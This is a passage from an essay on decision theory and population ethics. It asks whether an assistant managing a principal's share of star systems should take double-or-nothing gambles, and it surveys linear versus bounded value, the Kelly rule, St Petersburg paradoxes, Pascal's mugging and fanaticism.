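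The principal in the worked example is cautious about the first million star systems and risk-neutral about the rest. An all-or-nothing offer makes the assistant treat both the same way. If the assistant can stake only part of the share, it should hold some back. At the running gamble's odds, the best amount to keep is about 470,000 star systems, less than half a millionth of the share. The principal would then have 470,000 star systems to live on after a loss, rather than one, and would give up almost nothing if the gamble succeeded. The option to hold some back is worth as much to them as another 11 million star systems for moral aims.

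If the principal also wants a varied region of their own, or wants to stay ahead of a rival, the share has to be divided further. The assistant would have to know roughly how much of the share each aim could use and how quickly the returns fall as more goes to it. A single number for the principal's risk tolerance would be wrong either for most of the share or for the part they live on.

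## The argument that moral value grows in proportion to resources

A principal who wants the share to do as much good as possible might reason that twenty shares can hold twenty times as many happy people as one, and that this is twenty times as good. If so, the assistant should accept the running gamble. The argument has four premises:

1. A good life counts the same wherever and whenever someone lives it.
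2. One more good life adds the same value, however many good lives there already are.
3. Resources turn into good lives at a roughly constant rate.
4. The best choice is the one with the highest expected moral value.

If each star system supports n good lives and each life is worth v, then w star systems are worth

V(w) = v × n × w.

Since the running gamble doubles the principal's expected star systems, it also doubles the expected number of good lives.

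### Why lives might simply add up

Someone a billion light-years away, or a billion years from now, enjoys life as much as a neighbour does, and it is hard to see why distance in space or time should make their happiness matter less. The principal may care more about family and friends, but that is no reason to value strangers in the twentieth share less than strangers in the first.

Counting everyone equally can also weaken the case for gambling, because the people who would live on other owners' shares count too. If the principal wins stars from owners who would have filled them with equally good lives, the win adds no moral value. The running gamble brings the principal one extra share on average. If the other owners would have done nine tenths as much good with that share, the expected gain is worth only a tenth of a share. The gamble has its full moral value only if the extra stars would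 otherwise go to waste, as the rest of this section assumes.

The premise that each extra life adds the same value is the most disputed, and anyone who believes in a ceiling on value must reject it. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the common view that extra people add more value when the population is small than when it is large. Cowen (2001), in *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion*, gives a reason to doubt this view. If the total value of welfare has a cap, discovering many other planets full of people would make all our lives worth much less, perhaps almost nothing. Any view on which extra lives add less and less value has a milder form of the same problem, unless it ignores distant people.

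A supporter of diminishing value can answer that a life would still be worth as much to the person living it, and only its contribution to the value of the world would shrink. Even so, the discovery would make it less important to prevent a disaster on Earth, which seems wrong.

The premise about resources is easier to defend. A principal with twenty shares can do in each whatever they would have done with one. Even if the first share contains the most useful stars, the gamble is worth taking unless the other nineteen are, on average, less than half as productive.

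### What Bostrom's argument needs

Bostrom uses all four premises in *Astronomical Waste*, though he loosens some of them. He requires a way of evaluating outcomes that doesn't discount the future and is "aggregative", meaning that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other people are happy. Besides his figure of ten billion biological humans per star, he gives one for simulated people. A star could power about 10⁴² computer operations a second and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, which allows 10²⁵ people per star. That is a million billion times as many, but each star still supports the same number of people, so twenty shares remain twenty times as good as one. Finally, he takes the goal to be something like maximising the expected number of worthwhile lives.

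Bostrom's main conclusion, that preventing extinction matters far more than settling space quickly, doesn't need premises this strong. If galaxies remain usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of that time. A one-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction also lowers the expected total by 1%, so the number of stars cancels out of the comparison. He adds that value need only be partly aggregative. For example, variety might matter too, and might become harder to add as the population grows.

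The number of stars doesn't cancel out in the running gamble, because the choice is between different amounts of space. A principal can therefore agree with Bostrom about extinction and still refuse the gamble.

### Why the premise about risk needs its own argument

The premises about lives and resources imply that twenty shares contain twenty times as much value as one, but they don't determine how to rank gambles. A principal could consistently accept them and rank gambles by the expected square root of moral value. This principal would refuse the running gamble, as would one whose value grows with the square root of resources.

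Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* also lists impartiality, additivity and risk neutrality as separate commitments. He argues that someone who holds all three may be unable to rank any real options, because the possible values of humanity's future have no well-defined average if extreme outcomes are likely enough. The running gamble has two outcomes of known size, so it avoids this problem as long as the principal ignores what the winnings might lead to later.

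In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for the premise about risk. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains it with almost no mathematics. Harsanyi assumes that expected utility theory applies both to what is good for each person and to what is good overall. He also assumes ex-ante Pareto, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall.

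A simplified version of the proof has two people, Ann and Bob, who can each have either a good life or a poor one. Let the outcome in which both have poor lives score 0. Let A be the score if only Ann has a good life, B the score if only Bob does, and X the score if both do. Now compare two coin tosses:

- On heads, both get good lives. On tails, neither does.
- On heads, only Ann gets a good life. On tails, only Bob does.

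Ann has a 50% chance of a good life either way, and so does Bob. Since the tosses are equally good for each of them, they must be equally good overall, so their expected scores are equal:

½X + ½ × 0 = ½A + ½B.

It follows that X = A + B. If Ann and Bob count equally, two good lives score twice as much as one. By the same reasoning, three good lives score three times as much, and so on. Expected utility theory averages these scores, so in a small-scale version of the running gamble, a 10% chance of giving twenty people good lives is twice as good as giving one person a good life for certain.

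Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the assumptions. Only the first toss might leave nobody with a good life. Someone who thinks this makes it worse than the second toss must accept that a gamble can be worse overall without being worse for anyone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite philosophers and economists who do reject ex-ante Pareto for gambles, and others who reject part of expected utility theory.

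The economist Amartya Sen also objected that the utilities Harsanyi's theorem adds up need not be proportional to well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with five units of well-being each have a total score of about 4.5, while one person with ten and another with none have a total of only 3.2. To rule this out, a utilitarian needs the further claim that it is never worse for a person to take an even chance of doubling their well-being or losing it all. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that this claim looks implausible at first. They reply that Harsanyi's assumptions, together with impartiality, already require the same attitude to risk for everybody, and that neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. This reason is rather weak, but the running gamble hardly depends on it. The extra stars provide more lives of the same quality, and the proof makes the score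 proportional to the number of such lives, however utility varies with well-being.

A bigger gap in the proof is that Ann and Bob exist whichever way the coin lands, whereas most of the people in the extra nineteen shares will exist only if the principal wins. To extend the proof to them, a defender has to say that a chance of existing is good for a person who may never exist. Many philosophers deny that anyone is worse off for never having been born, and for them Harsanyi's argument does not settle the running gamble.

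### A wonderful society or a small chance of a much larger one

William MacAskill tests the argument with a choice that has the same odds as the running gamble. Humanity can either have a wonderful society for certain, or take a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of an equally wonderful society twenty times the size. If the four premises are true, the gamble has twice the expected value of the certain option. MacAskill thinks choosing the gamble would be problematic, but he also sees serious problems with views on which extra resources add less and less value, and he has no theory he is happy with.

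A defender can reply that the gamble seems so bad because extinction kills people who are already alive. The post *St. Petersburg Demon* describes a gamble that kills no one. A demon is about to create a universe with ten happy people, and offers a traveller a throw of three dice. If all three show six, the demon creates nothing. Otherwise he doubles the number of people he will create.

Suppose he repeats the offer after every successful throw. Each throw multiplies the expected number of people by 1.99, so a traveller who maximises that number keeps accepting. After a thousand throws, there is only a 1% chance that the universe will ever exist. The bet puts no living person at risk, yet the example made its author less confident that twice as many people are twice as valuable.

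*Flipping out*, a post about cosmic coin tosses, replies that our intuitions about such cases are terrible and that there is no paradox for someone who fully accepts the premise. The point about intuitions is a good reason to distrust our reaction to the demon, since nobody can picture ten people doubled a thousand times. It is less forceful against MacAskill's case, because the numbers that matter there, 10% and twenty, are easy to grasp.

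Richard Chappell argues in *Puzzles for everyone* that it is unfair to single out utilitarians. Every complete moral theory has to say what to do under uncertainty, and every known answer has ugly consequences in some cases, so one ugly consequence can't refute a theory. This is right, but it leaves open which theory is least bad. Chappell hopes to avoid at least some double-or-nothing gambles with existence by combining some partiality with diminishing value, which means giving up part of the argument that moral value grows in proportion to resources.

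A principal's values could also be only partly additive. Suppose they give 10 points to the existence of a flourishing civilisation and 1 point to each share's worth of happy people. In MacAskill's case, the safe option scores 11 and the gamble scores 0.1 × 30 = 3, so they refuse. In the running gamble, a loss still leaves ten billion people around one star. If that is enough for a flourishing civilisation, they keep the 10 points either way, and the gamble scores 12 to the safe option's 11. The same person can therefore refuse one gamble and accept the other at identical odds.

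If the prize is large enough, the additive part also determines the choice in MacAskill's case. This principal would risk extinction at the same odds for a society more than a hundred times the size. *The train to crazy town* takes from Cowen's 1996 article the general point that unless the value of extra welfare falls rapidly towards zero, enough of it outweighs everything else that matters according to a theory. The essay favours the view that some values can't be compared on a single scale. An assistant whose principal held that view would sometimes be unable to determine whether to accept an offer.

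### Repeated double or nothing

Hurka is also the source of a well-known puzzle about repeated bets. In it, pressing a button has a 51% chance of doubling all the value in the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. One press multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who maximises expected value presses it. If the button still works afterwards, they have the same reason to press it again.

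| Presses | Chance that anything is left | Multiple if every press succeeds | Expected multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 32 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 4.3 billion | 1.88 |

If the bets were for stars, a principal with one share would own every reachable star after about 32 wins, on the largest estimate of how many there are. They would have given up a trillion star systems for a one-in-two-billion chance of owning all the reachable stars, and their expected holdings would have less than doubled.

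Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is the best-known person to say he would play such a game. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), Tyler Cowen offered him a 51% chance of a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried accepted on the condition that the two Earths couldn't interact, because if people from the first might eventually have colonised the second anyway, adding it would not double the value. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

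FTX collapsed later that year. At Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud trial, Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, testified that he had talked about being willing to flip a coin that would destroy the world if he lost, as long as the world would be twice as good if he won. *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023) reproduces a court reporter's account of her testimony. At the sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan brought up the coin flip and added that the funds "were not his to use", in remarks that appear in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024). The collapse doesn't show whether moral value is linear, but even if it is, that would not have entitled Bankman-Fried to bet his customers' money.

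In its purest form, the puzzle has no last round. For any number of presses, planning to press once more has a higher expected value, so no stopping point is best. But someone who always follows the higher expected value never stops, and is certain to lose everything. Some philosophers conclude that value must be bounded. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) disagree, arguing in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that when an infinite series of acceptable bets adds up to a sure loss, this does not show that the person taking them is irrational.

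No contradiction arises when the number of rounds is fixed. A linear principal who could press up to ten times would plan in advance to press all ten times, would still agree with that plan at every stage, and would almost certainly end up with nothing.

### The Kelly rule

Professional gamblers and investors can avoid ruin by staking only part of what they own. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, gives the fraction to stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run.

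Suppose a gambler stakes a fraction f of their wealth in each round of the 51/49 game. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds, they win about 51% of the time, so the logarithm of their wealth grows per round by about

g(f) = 0.51 × ln(1 + f) + 0.49 × ln(1 − f).

The expected logarithm of the gambler's wealth is highest when the fraction staked, f, satisfies 0.51/(1 + f) = 0.49/(1 − f). This gives f = 0.02, so the gambler should stake 2%. Because the Kelly rule maximises expected logarithmic value, applying it to the running gamble's odds gives the stake that a principal with logarithmic value would choose, about 5%.

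The table compares three stakes over a thousand rounds of the 51/49 game. The typical result is the median, so half of all gamblers would end with less.

| Stake in each round | Typical multiple | Expected multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 400 million |

A gambler who stakes 10% typically loses 95% of their wealth, even though every bet is in their favour. Their average wealth is higher than the Kelly gambler's only because a few very lucky runs pull it up. If play continues long enough, the Kelly gambler will almost certainly be richer than someone who stakes any other fixed fraction.

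Some critics think this shows that maximising expected value is a mistake. *Exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* applies such an objection to Hurka's button. Expected value is an average over many possible histories, but a gambler or a civilisation lives through only one.

Someone whose value is linear in resources can accept all of this and still press the button. To them, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand times as much value is worth the same as the original amount for certain. The Kelly gambler will almost certainly end up ahead, which matters to someone who wants to be ahead or whose value is logarithmic, but not to someone who thinks the lives in the rare lucky history are worth as much as they would be in any other. To change this person's mind, a critic has to argue against one of the four premises.

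The rule is still useful to anyone who has only assumed that their value is linear in resources. If they are relieved to learn that they can stake 2% instead of everything, they probably care about more than the average outcome.

Even if a principal values resources linearly, their assistant has no reason to seek out all-or-nothing bets. If it splits each round's stake into many small, independent bets, the expected multiple stays the same and the principal is almost certain to get close to it. A linear principal is indifferent between the two ways of betting, so if the assistant might have misjudged their values, it should split the stake whenever it can.

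## The argument that value has an upper limit

A principal can believe that every happy life matters equally and still deny that twenty shares full of happy lives are twenty times as good as one. The simplest view of this kind is bounded total utilitarianism, which *Beyond Existential Risk* defines by the formula

V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o)).

Here o is an outcome and vᵢ(o) is the wellbeing of person i in that outcome, or zero if they never exist. The function f always rises but never passes some ceiling. Examples are the exponential bounded function and the S-shaped function tanh.

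Because f always rises, more total wellbeing is always better. The view therefore ranks outcomes exactly as ordinary total utilitarianism does, and differs from it only in how it ranks gambles.

### A society that already seems good enough

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, nature has recovered, and there is very little suffering. Suppose we could swap this society for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. The essay reports the intuition that no future, however good, would make the swap worthwhile.

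If extinction has a value of 0, anyone who shares this intuition must think that common-sense utopia has at least a thousandth of the value of the best possible future. If value were linear, it would have far less, because at Bostrom's figure of ten billion people per star, a hundred billion people need only ten star systems out of perhaps 4 × 10²¹.

Suppose a principal puts common-sense utopia halfway to the ceiling and uses the exponential function. One star system then gets them 7% of the way to the ceiling, and one share gets them so close to it that nineteen more add practically nothing. The running gamble scores about 0.16, compared with 1 for the certain share, so they refuse the gamble. They also refuse it if common-sense utopia is only a thousandth of the way to the ceiling, because the saturation scale is then about 10,000 star systems, which is still a tiny part of one share.

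This intuition may be unreliable. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, mention an experiment in which one group of people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another would to save 2,000. People who can't feel that difference are unlikely to have a good sense of how a hundred billion lives compare with 10³¹.

Even if the intuition is reliable, it supports only a curve that bends sharply, not an upper limit. For example, the curve ln(1 + w), where w is the number of star systems, has no upper limit, yet it gives common-sense utopia about 5% of the value of all the reachable stars. The case for an upper limit comes instead from the mathematics of gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes.

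### The St Petersburg game

In the St Petersburg game, which dates from the eighteenth century, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The expected winnings are

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Someone who values money linearly should therefore pay any price for a ticket, even though it has a 75% chance of paying $4 or less.

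If value is logarithmic, this game is worth only a few dollars. But the problem returns if the prizes grow fast enough that their *utility* doubles each time, which is possible for any utility function without a ceiling. If utility has a ceiling of 1, no gamble can have an expected utility above 1, because an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it.

Russell and Isaacs use a story to show how an infinite expected value can do harm. Lin values money linearly and owns a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger offers to swap it for another St Petersburg ticket and add $100. The round trip to meet the stranger costs $50, which the $100 would more than cover, so Lin sets off. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, which makes that ticket worth $16. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it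 and goes home $50 poorer.

Lin would have done the same if the stranger's ticket had paid a billion dollars. Planning ahead doesn't prevent a loss either. In another version of the story, she foresees that learning her own ticket's result would lead her into a bad trade, so she pays $50 not to learn it.

Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into a list of cases, each with positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another in every case, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better in some case, it is better overall. Whichever of the two tickets is played first, and whatever it pays, Lin would then prefer the other, unplayed ticket. The principle therefore implies that each ticket is better than the other, which is impossible.

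When the list of cases is finite, this is Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, part of the foundation of expected utility theory. Russell and Isaacs argue that the main reasons for accepting Savage's principle apply equally to infinite lists. If they are right, a linear principal who uses expected utility theory to defend the running gamble is relying on arguments that also count against unlimited value.

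### An impossibility result

Christiano proved a related result in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022). Write A < B for "B is better than A", and ½A + ½B for a coin toss between A and B. The theorem concerns three conditions on a person's preferences between gambles:

- **Antisymmetry.** It is never the case that both A < B and B < A.
- **Unbounded utilities.** There is a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless series of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₃, … such that X₀ < ½X₀ + ½X₁ and, for every n from 1 upwards, Xₙ < ½X₀ + ½Xₙ₊₁.
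- **Dominance.** Take two lists of gambles, A₁, A₂, … and B₁, B₂, …, and probabilities p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. If Aᵢ < Bᵢ for every i, then the gamble that gives each Aᵢ with probability pᵢ is worse than the one that gives each Bᵢ with probability pᵢ.

The second condition means that each outcome in the series is more than twice as good as the one before. If the number of star systems were unlimited, value that is linear in star systems would satisfy this condition when X₀ is no star systems and each later Xₙ is 3ⁿ star systems.

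The theorem is that no preferences satisfy all three conditions. To prove it, consider the gamble

L = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + (1/16)X₃ + …

Replace each prize with something better. X₀ becomes a coin toss between X₀ and X₁, X₁ becomes a coin toss between X₀ and X₂, and so on. By dominance, the new gamble is better than L. It is

½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₃) + …

In the new gamble, X₀ has a total chance of ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + …, which is ½. X₁ has a chance of ¼, X₂ has ⅛, X₃ has 1/16, and so on. These are the chances in L, so the two gambles are the same. L is therefore better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

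The proof doesn't assume that the person has a utility function, or even that they can compare every pair of options. Someone who wants to keep unlimited value can give up dominance, but Christiano shows that they have to give up more if both good and bad outcomes are unlimited. Suppose a gamble has prizes worth +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with chances of ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. The prizes contribute +0.5, −0.75, +1.125, −1.6875 and so on to the average. If we pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is negative. If we leave the first alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first and every pair are positive. The same gamble can therefore be divided into parts that are all worse than nothing or into parts that are all better than nothing.

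Christiano thought that anyone committed to unlimited value in both directions might do best to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. He later became more sympathetic to giving up dominance instead.

### What the theorem leaves open

The researcher Scott Garrabrant replied to Christiano that unlimited utilities cause trouble only when extreme outcomes are too likely. If the probabilities shrink fast enough as the outcomes get more extreme, expected utility stays finite and no St Petersburg game arises. Christiano doubted that this helps with the number of happy people in the universe, because his own uncertainty about that number already resembles the game.

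Others have tried to give the game an infinite value and keep calculating. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes, and values the game at log₂ ω, where ω is one of those infinite numbers. A half chance of playing is then worth half as much, as it should be. Russell and Isaacs object to any proposal of this kind. An outcome worth an infinite amount would be better than everything the game can pay, so nobody should swap it for a ticket. The ticket therefore can't have the same value as that outcome.

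A simpler response appeals to physics. One commenter noted that Christiano's theorem doesn't apply if only finitely many outcomes are possible, which is plausible if a limited region of space can hold only a limited amount of information. Suppose the St Petersburg game paid in shares and stopped when it had paid out every reachable star. On the largest estimate, there are about 4 billion shares to win, so the game would be worth about 33 shares to a linear principal. That is a lot for a game that usually pays two or four shares, but it isn't paradoxical.

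A defender of the ceiling can reply that nobody should be certain of current physics. Even so, the theorem doesn't show where the ceiling is. A principal whose value levels off only at a trillion times the number of reachable stars satisfies dominance and still accepts the running gamble. The principal has a reason to refuse only if the ceiling is much lower, and to argue for a lower ceiling the defender has to go back to intuitions like the one about common-sense utopia.

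### Lives elsewhere

*Beyond Existential Risk* objects that a ceiling makes present choices depend on how well things went in ancient societies or are going on alien planets. In the terms that Tarsney and Thomas use, a view is separable if adding the same unaffected population Z to both options never changes which is better. For any populations X and Y,

X + Z is better than Y + Z if and only if X is better than Y.

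Bounded total utilitarianism passes this test when outcomes are certain, since a larger total is always better, but it can fail when there is risk. Suppose f(x) = x/(x + 1), the formula from the toy version of MacAskill's view about variety, where x is the number of shares full of happy people. If nobody lives outside the principal's share, the principal refuses the running gamble. If happy aliens already fill 17 shares' worth of stars, the principal is indifferent, and if they fill more, the principal accepts.

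The essay adds that a large enough background population makes a bounded view act almost like a linear one. This is true of only some bounded curves.

| Happy lives elsewhere, in shares | Score of twenty shares if f(x) = x/(x + 1) | Score of twenty shares if f is exponential, saturation scale 1 share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 17 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 1.6 |

Under the exponential function, a background population shrinks the value of every option by the same factor, so the comparison between them doesn't change. A defender who chooses this function therefore answers both objections, at least when the background doesn't depend on the gamble. Tanh behaves nearly the same way once the background is large, but no other function with a ceiling has this property exactly, and it would be surprising if morality followed that one formula. The exponential function also has no floor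 and falls faster and faster below zero, so twice as much suffering is more than twice as bad.

Another reply is to put the ceiling on the difference that humanity makes and ignore everyone else. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that this violates stochastic dominance, the principle that a gamble is better if it improves the chance of reaching some level of value and never lowers the chance of reaching any other. Suppose a distant galaxy is equally likely to hold nobody or 10 billion happy people. One project adds 10 billion happy people for certain. Another adds 21 billion if the galaxy is empty and nobody if it is inhabited. The first project leaves the universe with an even chance of 10 or 20 billion people, and the second with an even chance of 10 or 21 billion. The second is better for the universe, yet someone who puts a low ceiling on the difference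 humanity makes will choose the first, because they prefer adding 10 billion for certain to an even chance of adding 21 billion.

In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, Petra Kosonen raises the problem that if total wellbeing passes through a bounded function, the view will sometimes favour gambles that are better for nobody and worse for some. For example, there might be two groups of people, each large enough to fill a share. One option has a 51% chance of giving both groups good lives, and otherwise gives them to neither. The other gives good lives to one group, chosen by a coin toss. Everybody has a better chance under the first option, 51% instead of 50%. With f(x) = x/(x + 1), however, the first scores 0.34 and the second scores 0.5.

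The defender can answer that it is worth giving up one percentage point each to make sure that somebody flourishes. This means rejecting ex-ante Pareto, as some critics of Harsanyi's proof already do.

### Suffering without a floor

The intuition that value has an upper limit doesn't apply to bad outcomes. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical "common-sense infernotopia" in which the resources of the whole solar system support beings who live long lives in agony. Having ten times as many victims seems much worse, and plausibly ten times as bad. However bad a world is, it seems possible to make it twice as bad by making it bigger.

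If goodness has an upper limit and badness does not, humanity's survival becomes hard to justify. If a common-sense utopia is close to that limit, then by the essay's estimate the worst use of all the reachable stars would be over 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Survival would then be bad in expectation if the chance of that worst outcome were more than one in 10²², and nobody can be confident that the chance is smaller than that.

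The same reasoning applies to a single share. Suppose the best possible future scores 1, a common-sense utopia fills ten star systems and scores 0.5, and a given amount of suffering is equally bad however much there already is. A share full of suffering then scores about −50 billion. If the chance of that outcome exceeds one in 50 billion, the principal would do better to have the assistant leave most of the share empty. They should also refuse nineteen more shares, even as a gift, unless they could leave those empty too.

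A defender of an upper limit on value can add a lower limit too. Defenders who relied on the St Petersburg argument need one anyway, because Russell and Isaacs's principle rules out endless doublings of badness as well as goodness. An upper limit alone also lets tiny chances of enormous suffering determine every decision, which is much the same problem that the upper limit was meant to solve for enormous goods.

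But *No Easy Eutopia* finds every version of the floor implausible. If the view scores good and bad separately, each with its own limit, then more suffering hardly counts in a world near the floor, so the view could favour adding any amount of it in exchange for a few happy lives. If the view instead subtracts bad from good before applying the curve, then near the floor it could favour a coin toss between vastly more suffering and just enough happiness to cancel the suffering that already exists.

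Separate scoring also has the odd result that a single utopia's worth of suffering removes at least half of all achievable value, if common-sense utopia is at least halfway to the ceiling and good and bad are symmetrical. A principal could fill almost a trillion star systems with happy people and lose half the value because about ten went wrong. Subtracting the bad from the good first avoids this but lets small changes have very large effects. A future with a million galaxies of suffering and just enough galaxies of happiness to balance them would be no better than extinction, yet adding one small utopia would make it a mostly great future.

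The least bad option may be to accept a lower limit on value that is far below the upper limit. Suffering could then keep getting worse over any range people can imagine, and the problem with endless series would be avoided. But if the lower limit is so low that even a tiny chance of reaching it outweighs everything good, this option would still not justify survival.

### How high the ceiling could be

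*Beyond Existential Risk* discusses the ceiling because it might support Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. If nearly every future in which humanity survives comes close to the ceiling, there is little to gain from making those futures better. To support Maxipok, the ceiling must be low enough for most of those futures to reach. It must also be high enough that the present world isn't already near it, or there would be little to gain from survival either. According to the essay, this range is too narrow to rely on.

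The case against the running gamble holds over a wider range of saturation scales. With the exponential function and no floor, the principal refuses at any saturation scale below the break-even point of 11.7 shares, or nearly 12 trillion star systems. If the saturation scale is much less than one star system, the gamble hardly matters, because even the loser keeps almost everything of value. Between these limits, the principal has a strong reason to refuse across about thirteen powers of ten. The estimates based on common-sense utopia, from about 14 to 10,000 star systems, fall well inside that range.

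### A ceiling on what one person cares about

A principal might think that the value of happy lives has no limit and still find that their own concern for them is limited. They could agree that a second share of happy people would be as good for the world as the first, but want it less. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends a bounded utility function as a description of its author's preferences. It appeals to several intuitions and does not claim to offer a proof.

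A personal ceiling avoids much of the problem with lives elsewhere, because a person's wishes needn't be impartial and can leave out distant aliens. The principal can also accept that ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, even if they can't care ten times as much. But if their concern about suffering has no limit, they still face the problem of leaving the share empty.

The philosopher Vann McGee objected to bounded utility even for one person's own future. He argued that if the value of a long and happy life has a ceiling, a thousand years of utter happiness that begin late enough must be worth less to the person now than a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs agree that this preference is weird, but they point out that the argument depends on a Snickers bar adding the same utility however long and happy the rest of life will be.

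Russell and Isaacs also discuss a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne that doesn't need this assumption. Methuselah would give up a sure dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, provided the extra life was long enough. His preferences seem sensible, yet someone could use them to build a St Petersburg game out of years of life and lead him into the same losses as Lin. Russell and Isaacs say they don't know what to think about the case. But it shows that a principal who wants to live as long as possible could reasonably deny that their values have an upper limit.

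An assistant may need to find out which kind of upper limit its principal has in mind. Suppose the principal refuses the running gamble because one share is "enough", and astronomers later discover that the universe is full of happy people. The discovery could be a reason to accept the next offer if the principal meant that the world's value levels off slowly, as in x/(x + 1), but not if they meant that one share is all they want.

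## Tiny chances of enormous gains

A principal who denies that value has an upper limit may accept the running gamble without much discomfort, because a 10% chance is large enough to hope for. But if the prize is big enough, a gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning also has a higher expected value than the share, and an assistant that maximises expected value will give up the share to take it.

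Philosophers call the general view fanaticism. On this view, for any sure good, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, some finite prize is so large that getting it with that probability is better than getting the sure good.

A fanatical principal need not be risk-neutral in resources. A principal with logarithmic value refuses even a coin toss for every reachable star. Yet they would give up their share for a one-in-a-million chance of enough star systems (more than a 1 followed by 12 million zeros), because the logarithm has no ceiling. A principal with an exponential curve and a saturation scale of 1,000 shares accepts the running gamble but is not fanatical. One share already gives them about 0.1% of all the value they could ever have, so they would not trade it for less than about a 0.1% chance of any prize, however large.

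Risk neutrality also limits how small a chance a principal would accept, if prizes are limited to the reachable stars. There are at most about 4 billion shares to win, so a risk-neutral principal would not give up their own share for less than a one-in-4-billion chance of winning them all. If someone promises a larger prize, this limit no longer holds.

### A stranger's promise

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and instead offers to repay the philosopher Blaise Pascal by magic tomorrow if he hands over his wallet. Pascal thinks the value of happy days adds up without limit, and the money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger therefore promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. At those odds, the promise is worth 100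 happy days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Suppose a stranger offers the principal's assistant a similar deal, in which the principal gives up the whole share today in return for 10¹⁸ shares tomorrow. If the assistant gives the stranger the same odds of keeping his promise as Pascal gave the mugger, the offer is worth 100 shares on average, and a principal with linear value should take it. The stranger is promising 250 million times as many stars as anyone could reach, so he is almost certainly lying. But the assistant can't be certain about physics, and whatever odds it gives, the stranger can promise enough shares to make the offer worth taking on average.

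The assistant might answer that bigger promises are less believable, as Pascal does when the mugger first offers him money. But this blocks every offer only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and ordinary scepticism doesn't guarantee that. The assistant might also suppose that some other being secretly rewards owners who refuse. The two possibilities cancel out only if they are equally likely for prizes of the same size, and the stranger's word is at least slight evidence that he is telling the truth.

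Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, named the problem in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging* and admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. In the version that circulates on the forum LessWrong, the mugger threatens to torture simulated people. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a firm policy of ignoring blackmail deals with that version but not with Bostrom's, in which the mugger offers a reward.

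In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and, instead of invoking magic, appeals to the tiny chance that everyday actions affect humanity's long-term future. This version would be harder for an assistant to avoid, because almost anything it did with the share could have some minute chance of leading to an enormous gain.

### Ten thousand swaps

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that refusing all such offers has a drawback, even though it sounds like common sense. In their story, a devil offers a dying person a series of swaps for a ticket that is good for one more year of happy life. In a version with shares, the principal starts with a ticket that is certain to yield one share. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999.

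| Swaps | Prize if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 share | 100% |
| 1 | 10 shares | 99.9% |
| 9 | 1 billion shares | 99.1% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ shares | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ shares | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ shares | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks favorable on its own, but taking all of them means trading a trillion star systems for a ticket that will almost certainly win nothing. Here, unlike in Hurka's repeated bets, no round is played until the end, so the principal can compare all the tickets in advance.

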